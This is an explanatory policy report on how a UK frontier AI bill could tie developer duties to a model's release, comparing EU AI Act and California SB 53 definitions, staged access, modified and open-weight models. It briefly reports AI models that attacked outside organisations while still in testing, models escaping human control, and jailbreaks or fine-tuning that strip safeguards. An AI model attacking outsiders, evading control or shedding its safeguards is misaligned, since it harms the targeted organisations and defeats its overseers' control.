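# Which AI models a UK frontier AI bill would cover if its duties applied at release

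## The proposed UK bill and the question of its scope

Labour governments in the United Kingdom have promised a frontier artificial intelligence (AI) bill since 2024. It would put binding duties on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By 4 December 2026 ministers had published neither a bill nor a draft, so there is no official definition of the models it would cover. One way to define them is to attach the duties to a visible event, the release of a model, which happens when its developer makes it available to anyone outside the company.

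### Models, products and developers

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A company trains a model by using software that processes enormous quantities of text, images and code and adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. A product is what the customer uses. ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has changed its model many times without changing the product's name. One model can also be used in thousands of products built by other firms, from a bank's help desk to a programmer's editor. The developer is the company that trained the model, and ministers have promised to regulate developers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, but this definition is far too loose for a statute.

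So far Britain has regulated AI at the point of use. By 2022 the government had adopted a strategy it called "pro-innovation", under which existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. The IBTimes UK article *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* lists the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority, and the communications regulator Ofcom. If a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, regulators act against the bank. None of them has a general power over the model before the bank gets it. The government argues that this approach leaves room for innovation while regulators who already know each sector watch for risks there.

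The approach works less well when the danger comes from the model and no regulated business is using it. This happened in the summer of 2026, when models still being tested attacked outside organisations. According to ITPro's *Reports*, the ICO told Reuters that it was monitoring developments and was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but its remit is data protection. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie concedes that the case for model-level rules in 2024 relied heavily on abilities that AI might one day have. He argues that AI now has those abilities, whereas two years ago the best systems could barely search the web on their own.

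### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

One public body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examines models before deployment. The major developers give it access under voluntary agreements, and its staff assess what the models can do and what risks they carry, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, that it has over a hundred technical experts. Its American equivalent has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV (2026).

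AISI cannot compel any of this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, states that AISI is not a regulator. According to the report, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

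The arrangement faltered in September 2026. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* recounts a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

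A legal right of access would have changed Anthropic's position in September but not the White House's, and the company could have received opposite instructions from two governments. The committee observes that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A UK bill would therefore largely concern foreign companies, whatever definition it adopts.

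Several supporters of a bill do not want AISI to enforce it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body and warns that regulatory powers would threaten the trust placed in it. The Commons committee also wants a separate regulator. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a report from Oxford, favours putting AISI at arm's length from ministers and leaves open who should regulate.

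### Threshold, trigger and duty

Public debate about the bill tends to conflate the threshold, the trigger and the duty, which a drafter has to settle separately. The threshold is the test for which models or companies the law covers. The trigger is the event that makes a duty apply. The duty is what the developer then has to do.

Suppose Parliament required any company that has trained a model using more than a stated amount of computing power to give AISI access to it thirty days before release. The amount of computing power is the threshold, the approaching release is the trigger, and giving access is the duty. If Parliament moved only the trigger, to the start of training, the law would still cover every model it covered before, but AISI would hear of each one months earlier, and the law would also cover models that the company never releases. If Parliament instead kept the release trigger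 and removed the threshold, every student who uploads a small model to a public website would have to give AISI access thirty days beforehand.

If the bill's duties applied at release, it would still need a threshold to single out the most powerful models, because people release weak models all the time. The duties would then cover only models that pass the threshold and that someone releases or is about to release, so even a highly capable model would not be covered while it was kept unreleased with no release imminent.

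In practice, how widely the bill can apply depends on how demanding its duty is. Parliament can cover many developers if they only have to send a notification, but if they have to hold back a product while officials test it, ministers will want to be sure that the law covers only the companies they have in mind.

### From the manifesto to the 2025 delay

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, made a weaker commitment. The government would seek to establish legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Steptoe's *The UK's AI framework still in developmental stages* notes that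 the speech contained no AI bill, although earlier reports had led people to expect one.

These two sentences remain the nearest thing to an official statement of scope. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* contrasts them with the European Union's AI Act, whose scope is far broader. The word "handful" implies that few companies would be covered. A definition that covered fifty would break the promise, as would one that left out OpenAI. "Most powerful" is a relative term, so a model that qualified in 2024 might not qualify now. Both sentences also refer to companies that *develop* models, and neither mentions release. The manifesto's phrase "safe development and use" covers what happens both before and after release.

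A draft bill was due by the end of 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), but none appeared. The fullest description of the government's plan comes from press reports of its postponement. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, says the government had planned a narrow bill on language models like ChatGPT, which would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. In effect, the bill would have turned the voluntary testing agreements into a legal obligation.

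In 2025 the government put that bill off. Mediafax gives the reasons as a wish to stay in line with the Trump administration and a fear of discouraging investment in AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would bring in a "comprehensive" bill in the next session instead, and the government wanted it to deal with copyright too, over which ministers were fighting a bitter battle with musicians and other artists. A bill that had been about a few developers thus acquired a second subject with a much larger set of interested parties. The public was hardly the obstacle. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes that Mediafax cites, 88% of respondents wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks. (The question was about products, and the answer does not settle what people would want done about models.)

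The comprehensive bill did not appear either. In December 2025 LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed "competing priorities" for its absence. In March 2026 Computer Weekly found neither a bill nor a consultation, although the government had indicated that frontier AI needed an Act of Parliament. The article predicted that the next King's Speech would contain nothing specific on AI. The new session opened in May 2026, and in September a legal commentary on Mondaq confirmed that the dedicated AI bill had still not appeared.

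### The position under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, as AI minister, a seat in the Cabinet. Narayan has since said that legislation is an option if needed. He told Reuters in August that if regulation began to look like a way to keep the public safe, "of course, we will look at it". He was less open to a bill at the Labour conference. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

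That argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners but does not face a ban. Breese also describes Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. This is the stronger objection where the bill's scope is concerned, because copyright law, however it treats training in Britain, puts no safety duty on a model that a company trains in California and then offers to British customers.

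Pressure on ministers grew during September. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill to address threats to human rights. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill has no government backing and is unlikely to become law. Members of the House of Lords proposed "kill-switch" amendments that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down as a last resort. The government rejected them, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK could not "simply turn AI off", according to a second commentary on Mondaq (2026).

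The Lords had aimed their amendments at the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the only government bill now before Parliament that comes close to the subject. It sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Its scope depends on which services need protecting, so developing a powerful model does not by itself bring a company under the bill. In his October speech Narayan promised government amendments on "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that many details were still being worked out, and that the success of a reporting regime would depend on which organisations it covered and what counted as "frontier". If the amendments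 bind AI developers, ministers will need to define which companies are covered for this bill before they do so for any other.

On the day of the speech, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 relayed a report that the government was drawing up plans to make frontier companies submit safety reports and accept monitoring (*英国政府拟强制前沿人工智能企业报告安全风险并接受监测*). The article does not identify its source and may describe the same cyber amendments in stronger language, so it is weak evidence of a separate bill. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

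The fullest proposal has come from the Commons committee, which published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The report finds ten gaps in the country's protections and states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the proposed remedy, an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, with a regulator that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. The duties would fall on developers of "designated high-risk systems".

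According to Mondaq's commentary, the next King's Speech, which would open a new session, is unlikely before late 2027. The government could introduce a bill without announcing it there, but Burnham gave no sign of planning to when he appeared before the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs on 30 November. He read out parts of a letter in which AISI said, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the official account of his evidence, lists four international "guardrails" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The account does not mention a frontier AI bill. The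 domestic legislation it names is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with a further amendment to commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.

Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to the Cyprus Mail. Later that week, The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* looked at his options and discussed the G20 and Britain's data centres, but did not mention a bill.

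### Where the idea of regulating at release comes from

No minister has proposed a clause under which a frontier AI bill's duties would begin at release. The idea can be traced only to reports and remarks about testing. In Mediafax's account of the 2024 plan, companies would submit models to AISI, but the account gives no deadline. It is reasonable to infer that compulsory testing would have happened before release, since AISI's voluntary testing does. ITPro wrote in August 2026 that Narayan would consider regulation "to force testing before deployment if needed", but that is the outlet's wording, and his own, quoted above, was vaguer. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) quotes his most direct statement about release, from the October speech: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He was appealing to companies and left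 them to judge whether they could control the risks.

Set against the three questions of threshold, trigger and duty, the proposals look like this.

| Proposal | Threshold | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto and King's Speech, 2024 | "Most powerful" models, a "handful" of companies | None stated; the wording concerns development | Unspecified "requirements" |
| Narrow bill, as Mediafax reported it | Language models of the ChatGPT type | None reported | Submit models to AISI for testing |
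| Narayan's August 2026 remarks, as ITPro reported them | None stated | Before deployment | Testing |
| Plans that 钛媒体 relayed, October 2026 | "Frontier" companies | None stated | Safety reports and monitoring |
| Commons committee, November 2026, as the Society for Computers & Law reported it | "Designated high-risk systems" | During development, before deployment, and after material changes | Substantiate safety claims, give evaluators access |

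The committee has gone furthest in saying when duties should begin, and it wants them to begin before release. It asks for independently scrutinised safety assessments before high-risk systems go into use, which is an ordinary pre-release duty. But it also lists the lack of controls on training, testing and internal deployment as a separate gap, and says the new safeguards must apply while developers are still building their systems. A bill whose duties applied only at release would give legal force to roughly what AISI does now by agreement, but would not add the missing controls on training, testing and internal deployment.

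A duty to test a model "before deployment" could begin much earlier than a duty to test it "before release", because a developer can deploy a model among its own staff for months without releasing it. Ministers and journalists use the two terms interchangeably, and they often do refer to the same event.

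## What counts as releasing a model

In ordinary use, releasing a model means making it available to anyone outside the company that developed it. A statute needs a more precise definition, because a company's lawyers will test every word before they accept that a duty applies. The definition has to settle what the developer hands over, who receives it, where the recipient is, and whether the model is new or an old one that the developer has changed. The European Union and California have both legislated on this, and their laws treat several awkward cases differently.

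### What the developer hands over

Most people use a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT, on a website or in an app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and build the answers into a product. In both cases users receive only the model's answers. The model stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud supplier, so the developer can watch for misuse, alter the model or cut a customer off.

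The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, also called weights. Anyone can then download them and run the model without asking, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers may also supply copies privately. For example, a bank that wants to keep its data on its own machines may pay to run a copy of the model there, under a contract that forbids it to pass the copy on.

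A statute's definition of release has to cover letting people use a model as well as giving them a copy. If it covered only copies, it would include a public download or a copy supplied to a bank but miss ChatGPT, whose users never receive the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of both kinds, including software libraries, APIs, public repositories, physical copies, cloud services, copies on a customer's own infrastructure, web chatbots and mobile apps. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

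The case is harder when outsiders receive only what the model produces. A developer could keep a model to itself, use it to write software, and sell the software. The developer has not released the model in the ordinary sense, because no customer has sent it a request. It is less certain whether this counts as a release under European law.

### The European wording

Under the EU's AI Act, a company takes on the duties of a model "provider" by placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, contain three similar phrases:

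- "Making available on the market" is the supply of a model or an AI system "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
- "Placing on the market" is "the first making available", so it happens once, and any number of further supplies can follow.
- "Putting into service" is the supply of an AI system for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it for the first time or "for own use in the Union".

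In the EU AI Act, a system is roughly what a customer would call a product, and a model is the main component inside it. A company can place either on the market but can put only a system into service. This wording predates the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists a narrower definition of "safety component" among the amendments but mentions no change to these three phrases.

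The market definitions are wide in one respect, because a single customer in the EU is enough and the developer need not offer the model to the public. They leave out supply that has no commercial side, such as a university lending a model to another university for joint research. They also leave out models still in development, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. (Some duties start earlier all the same. A developer that expects to pass the Act's threshold for the most advanced models has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that can fall before training is complete.)

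The text is difficult to apply when a developer uses its own model. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, help courts interpret it but do not create duties. Under Recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and then makes that system available or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself. Read literally, the recital means that a developer without any customers could place an unreleased model on the EU market on the day its engineers in Dublin start using a coding assistant built on it.

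The Commission seems to read the recital more narrowly. The examples in its guidelines include internal processes only if they are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affect people's rights in the Union. A model that sifts job applications in Paris would probably meet the second condition, but one that drafts the staff newsletter would meet neither. It is unclear whether the company that sells software written by its secret model would meet the first, because the guidelines do not explain when a process becomes essential.

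The answer matters to developers because the Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. If a UK bill borrowed the phrase "placing on the market", it would raise the same argument about whether a developer's own use counts. It would be simpler to define "release" as giving outsiders access and to write a separate rule for internal deployment, which has its own risks.

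### California's wording

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text, held in an online archive of AI laws.

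This definition is broader than the European test in some ways. It doesn't require commercial activity, so giving a model to a charity counts as deployment. It also has no geographical limit, so supplying a model only to customers in London counts too. "Use" covers chat products and APIs, "copying" covers downloads, and "combination with other software" covers firms that build the model into an app.

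The definition does not cover use by the developer's own staff, however heavy. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The company that sells software written by its secret model has therefore not deployed the model under California law, but it must still report if it is large enough.

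Two terms in SB 53's definition, "third party" and "primary", are loose. SB 53 does not define "third party", although it defines "affiliate" as a company under common control with another and uses that term when adding up a developer's revenue. A developer that passes a model to its parent company could argue that no third party has received it. The word "primary" is even more open to argument. Suppose a developer invites ten thousand customers to try an unfinished model for three months, and they use it for real work while the developer studies what goes wrong. The developer will call this evaluation, but the customers will see it as ordinary use, and the definition gives no way to decide whose purpose is primary. A UK bill could limit the exception to named testing bodies, or to testers who have agreed to use the model only for testing.

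The timing of California's duty also differs from what British ministers have talked about. The developer must publish a report on the model before "or concurrently with" deploying it, so it can publish the report at launch without having to show officials anything earlier. A UK bill that required testing before release would need to define release clearly enough for a developer to know weeks ahead that one was coming.

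### Chosen partners, testers and governments

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a selected group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human direction. Anthropic chose the recipients through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give them time to prepare their defences. Ritchie writes that the company's executives made the choice after discussions with businesses such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple, and that the British government had no formal say.

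Anthropic had released the model in the sense used here, because outsiders could use it. It had very probably also deployed the model under California's definition, because the partners were third parties looking for vulnerabilities in their own software, and evaluating the model was at most a side effect. Under EU rules, the model would have been placed on the market if even one company used it in an EU city such as Frankfurt, but not if access was confined to American offices.

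A bill that defined release as making a model available *to the public* would not have covered Mythos Preview. That would be a serious omission, since this model led the Chancellor to tell banks to prepare for a major security event. A developer could also easily avoid the bill's duties by selling access to five hundred large companies under private contracts and never offering the model to the public.

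Counting the first outside user as a release creates a different problem under staged access, where a developer releases a model to a chosen group first and to wider groups later, because each step changes the risk. If the duty applied only to the first step, as the word "first" in the European definition would suggest, a developer could meet it when giving the model to twenty vetted companies and have no further duty when opening it to millions of people. Applying the full duty at that step would also give developers less reason to start with a small group, as a regulator would usually want them to. Parliament could instead require developers to notify the regulator before any outsider gets access and to complete the full testing before general release. The regulator would need a power to ask for the testing sooner if a model has dangerous abilities, because even twenty companies can leak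 or misuse it.

The definition of release needs an exception for testing bodies. AISI had access to Mythos Preview to assess its dangerous capabilities. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before public release, as CSIS reports. If giving a model to anyone outside the company were a release, sending it to AISI would be one. A law that required AISI to test every model before release would then be circular, since the developer could not give AISI the model until AISI had tested it. California's exception for evaluation solves this. The AI Act has an exception for testing AI systems in real-world conditions, but no equivalent for models. However, a developer that lent a model to a testing body could argue that the model was still in development or that the loan was not a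 commercial supply.

A developer might build a model for one government department and supply it to nobody else. Under SB 53 this is a deployment, because the department is a third party. The developer's published assessment could still contain little, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Article 3 of the AI Act makes no exception for government customers, so any exemption for defence has to come from elsewhere in the Act. British ministers would presumably want an exemption for the intelligence agencies. If they exempted all public bodies, the exemption would also cover a model supplied only to the National Health Service, whose patients have as much interest in testing as anyone. An exemption limited to national security purposes would be safer.

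### Models that reach Britain from abroad

Most of the companies concerned are American or Chinese, so a UK bill has to specify what connection with Britain brings a release within the law. Under the simplest test, the duty applies when a developer makes a model available to people in the United Kingdom. The EU uses this test for its own market, wherever the developer is based. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, whom the Commission can contact, before they place a model on the market.

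The supply test is harder to apply when a British user reaches the model through someone else than when a company opens a British version of its website. For example, an American developer might sell API access to an American software firm, which builds the model into an accounting package and sells the package in Leeds. The developer has never dealt with anyone in Britain. In the equivalent European case, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the finished system goes on sale or into service there, and holds the original developer responsible. If the developer has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the software firm becomes the provider of the model instead. If the developer had sold access directly to a software firm inside the EU, that sale would have placed the model on the market, even before the accounting package existed.

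If the UK copied this rule, a start-up in Manchester could take on duties meant for one of the largest companies in the world. This would happen if a developer published an open-weight model abroad with a licence that forbids use in the UK, and the start-up ignored the licence and built the model into a product. Labour promised to regulate a "handful" of developers, and the start-up did not develop the model. Parliament could avoid this result by keeping the duties on the original developer and giving the regulator power to stop the supply of a model whose developer has not complied. The start-up might still lose its product, but it would not have to produce safety tests for a model it had no part in training.

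A developer that launches a model in the US and accepts British customers has plainly supplied it to people in the UK. But it would be unreasonable to treat the model as released in Britain if the developer blocks British internet addresses and a few people get round the block. A bill would usually deal with this by covering models that a developer offers to people in the UK, or knows that a significant number of them use.

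Governments can also take access away. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which the company had already released. The directive went by citizenship, so on its face an American in London could keep using Fable while a Briton in San Francisco could not. A UK rule based on location would count the American as a UK user but not the Briton. Drafters would also have to decide whether a developer's continuing duties, such as reporting incidents, still apply when most British users lose access.

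The main alternative to a test based on supply is one based on effect. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, written after a meeting of experts in Oxford, suggests applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Unlike a supply test, this would cover a model with no British users, such as one that criminals abroad could use to attack British hospitals.

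The word "could" makes the clause too broad. Almost any frontier model could do substantial harm in Britain, and its developer could foresee this, so the clause on its own would extend UK law to every leading developer in the world. Those without a British office or British customers would have little reason to obey. A developer also needs to know before release whether a duty applies, and it can check where it sells more easily than it can predict harm. The Oxford report partly addresses these problems. It proposes that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, and treats the clause as a backstop that would let ministers prevent harm directly in an emergency. That seems the right role for the clause. Routine duties could apply to models supplied to the UK, with a wider emergency power covering any model that could do substantial harm there.

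### When a changed model is a new release

Developers usually keep changing a model after it goes on sale. They train it further and replace the old version, sometimes without telling anyone. They fine-tune it, which means training it on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular task. They also give it new tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, without changing its parameters. If duties apply at release, the bill has to define which of these changes count as releases.

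The European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general abilities. It counts everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after it reaches the market, as part of the same model. An unannounced update or the developer's own fine-tuned version is therefore not a new placing on the market.

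The European definition of release works in the EU because developers' duties continue after release. Developers have to keep their documentation up to date, and for the most advanced models they must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. If a UK bill borrowed this definition but required only one round of testing before release, a developer could submit an early version for testing, release it, and then spend six months making it far more capable. The improved version would not have to be tested because it would not count as a new release.

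The definition also affects when developers must comply with the EU's own Act. Developers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If every later update belongs to the same model, a product that its developer has retrained several times since 2025 could still qualify for the 2027 deadline.

California's SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but it does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that includes how they decide whether a change is big enough, so each company in effect writes its own test. This lets engineers who know the model choose the measure, but a company that expects to make frequent updates has an obvious reason to set a high threshold. Smaller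 frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions but do not have to publish a framework, so they may have no written test.

New tools are the hardest change to classify. A model that could only answer questions may be able to carry out a long task by itself once it can browse the web and run code, even though its parameters have not changed. Removing a safety filter can change what users get from a model just as much. Under the Commission's approach, the developer of an advanced model would have to consider such changes in its continuing risk assessment, but they would not create a new model. California's SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough for someone to argue that the tools are part of the model and that adding them modifies it, though a court might well disagree.

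A UK bill would do better to judge a change by its effect on what the model can do than to list technical changes, because a list would quickly go out of date. The bill could require developers to notify the regulator of any update to the parameters and any major new tool, but to repeat the testing only when the change materially increased what the model could do. The Commons committee's proposal is similar in that it would have developers substantiate their safety claims again after material changes. The drawback is that someone has to measure the increase, and a developer that wants to avoid retesting will be tempted to measure it badly.

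### Models that somebody else has changed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and publish the result. Thousands of people do this, mostly to make a model better at a particular language or trade. If each of them counted as the developer of a new frontier model, the law would cover far more than a handful of companies. But exempting them all would let a company put enormous resources into improving a powerful open-weight model and release it without any legal duties.

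The European Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The one-third threshold is only an indication of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, which is the legal test.

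The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number would catch people who made modest changes to large models. A modifier usually keeps the number of parameters the same, so in practice it meets the threshold if it trains the model on about a third as much data as the original developer did.

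The modifier often does not know how much compute the original developer used. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a model in the Act's most advanced class, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model in the most advanced class with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a British company then retrains it with 4 × 10^25. The retraining uses about 13% of the original compute, well below the one-third line of 10^26, so the British company does not become the provider. If the original developer keeps its figure secret and the British company cannot estimate it, the line falls to 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification uses about twelve times that. The company then becomes a provider only because it does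 not know the original compute, so a UK bill that used this rule should also require developers of open-weight models to publish their training compute.

SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed number. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning another covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out the wording. The British company's 4 × 10^25 operations would pass that test, whatever the size of the original model, if the fine-tuning cost enough. A fixed number is easier to check because the modifier only has to know how much computing it used and what that cost, but as models grow, it covers proportionally smaller changes to them.

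When a modifier crosses the European threshold, its paperwork has to cover only the modification. But if the original model was in the most advanced class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risk. These rules don't specify who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The Commission decides case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would usually favour treating the original developer as the modifier.

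The European Commission repeats the one-third rule in its FAQ and says the cases it would catch are exceptional. The FAQ is undated, so it doesn't show whether the rule still stands in the same form. The July 2026 amendments to the Act dealt mainly with other matters, but Mondaq dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. The Commission published the guidelines containing the one-third rule exactly a year earlier, so Mondaq's date is probably a misprint for 2025. If the date is correct, the Commission has issued a newer version and the fraction may have changed.

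The rule is attractive for Britain because it would leave almost every company that adapts someone else's model outside the law. But compute is a poor guide to some dangerous changes. Someone who trains an open-weight model for an afternoon to stop it refusing requests for help with a weapon uses far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission makes those who make large modifications responsible on the ground that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen what they would do, which implies that the developer should foresee smaller changes. A UK bill that adopted the rule would need to make that explicit by requiring developers to test, before releasing an open-weight model, how easily others could remove its safeguards.

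## Why release is a convenient point to regulate

A precise definition of release is useful only if release is a good moment to impose duties. The case for it has four premises:

1. People outside the company can observe a release and date it.
2. The harms that a bill would address reach the public mainly when outsiders get access to a model.
3. Until release, the developer can still change the model or withhold it.
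4. Parliament can regulate what companies supply to people in the UK, even when the developer is abroad.

If all four premises hold, a duty tied to release applies to companies that have a reason to comply, at a moment the regulator can identify and while there is still time to act. Each premise has exceptions, which determine what else the bill would need.

### A date that a regulator can check

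A model's release date is usually public, because the developer has to tell customers when they can start using it. Training, by contrast, can go on for months without anyone outside the company noticing. If the duties applied from the start of training, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's records or inspect data centres, often in another country.

Small private releases are harder for a regulator to detect. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter in which AISI had only Anthropic's word for who was using Mythos 5.1. A regulator relying on the developer's word knows little more about a private release than it would about a training run. However, private releases become easier to detect as they grow, because more organisations know about them. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced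 on 2 June that it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. Each of those organisations knows when its access began and probably has a contract that proves it, so a developer would struggle to hide a release of that size, though it might hide one to three partners.

### Harm that needs a user

Some harms occur only when someone outside the company uses the model. Ritchie's examples include a model that starts sexual conversations with children and one that helps a criminal hack a bank or make a biological weapon. A check before release would come before these harms. He also lists models that escape human control, which can cause harm without an outside user. The models that attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them.

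That is a serious exception, and the bill would need a second set of rules to deal with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed both sets of rules for the United States on 30 November. His compulsory risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release to others, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

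Release is also a convenient point to address misuse by customers, because that is when one model starts to become thousands of products. Ritchie argues that if the government wants models to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), it can ask the developer once, or ask thousands of firms that have built the model into their products and have neither the expertise nor the means to fix it.

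### The last chance to change the model

Before release, the developer controls every copy of the model and can retrain it, add filters, limit who gets it or shelve it. Anthropic, for example, limited access to Mythos Preview in April. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

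A company may be reluctant to delay a model that is nearly ready, because it has already paid for the training and may have promised customers a date. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but Society for Computers & Law reports that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. These are good reasons to give somebody outside the company a say before launch, early enough for changes to be affordable.

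Another fair objection is that release is not the last chance to control a model that customers use through a chat product or an API, since the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model later. With an open-weight model, the developer can do neither. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that users can also bypass such a model's safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking it. If AISI discovers after publication that the model can design an attack on a power station, it can warn the power station but cannot take the model away from anyone who has downloaded it. A check made after publication is therefore worthless as a means of control.

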